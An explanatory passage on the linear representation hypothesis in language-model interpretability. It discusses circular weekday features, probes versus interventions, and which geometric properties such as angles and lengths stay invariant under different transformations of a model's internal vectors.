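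Lee and colleagues list the circle of the days of the week among the non-linear representations, but by their own definition it can be linear. A linear formula can't recover the day from the circle if the feature is a number from 1 to 7, but it can if the feature is a pair of coordinates on a circle. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover such coordinates.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's state, but not that the model uses it. Showing use requires changing the state and observing the corresponding change in the output. GPT-2 contains the circles, but there is no evidence that it uses them, since it can't do the weekday task. In Mistral, the interventions provide evidence that the circles are both present and used.

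None of this specifies whether a claim concerns directions or lengths. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one must also state which representations count as the same. If two versions of a model give identical outputs but one has all its internal vectors stretched, a claim about the model should hold for both. Allowing more kinds of change leaves fewer properties that are the same in every version.

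| Changes that leave the representation "the same" | Properties that survive |
| --- | --- |
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | parallel differences, number of dimensions, weighted averages |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | also angles and cosines |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | also lengths and distances |

Researchers can't choose freely among these rows, because the architecture already allows some changes to the vectors that don't affect the output. In attention, a model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by inner products. Stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys to match leaves every output the same, so the cosine between two keys isn't a property of what the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of numbers, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but they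 say researchers have to show that the geometry recurs in other training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

Researchers can also switch between rows within a single study without saying so. Yao and colleagues give the example of a vector for a model's refusal to answer. The researchers who found it added the full-length vector to the model's state in one experiment, and in another removed the state's component along the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, but the vector's length mattered only in the first.

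Yao and colleagues see the dispute between Park and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues as a disagreement about which inner product makes the concepts perpendicular. Only the maps in the lower two rows of the table preserve right angles, so whitening can create right angles. Any invertible linear map preserves whether some linear formula can separate held-out animal words from other words. This separation was also the part of the evidence that nonsense categories couldn't reproduce.

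The two readings of the hypothesis differ in a similar way. Claiming that the financial sense of *bank* has a particular length requires the bottom row, while the top row is enough to claim that the vector of *bank* is a weighted average of its senses.
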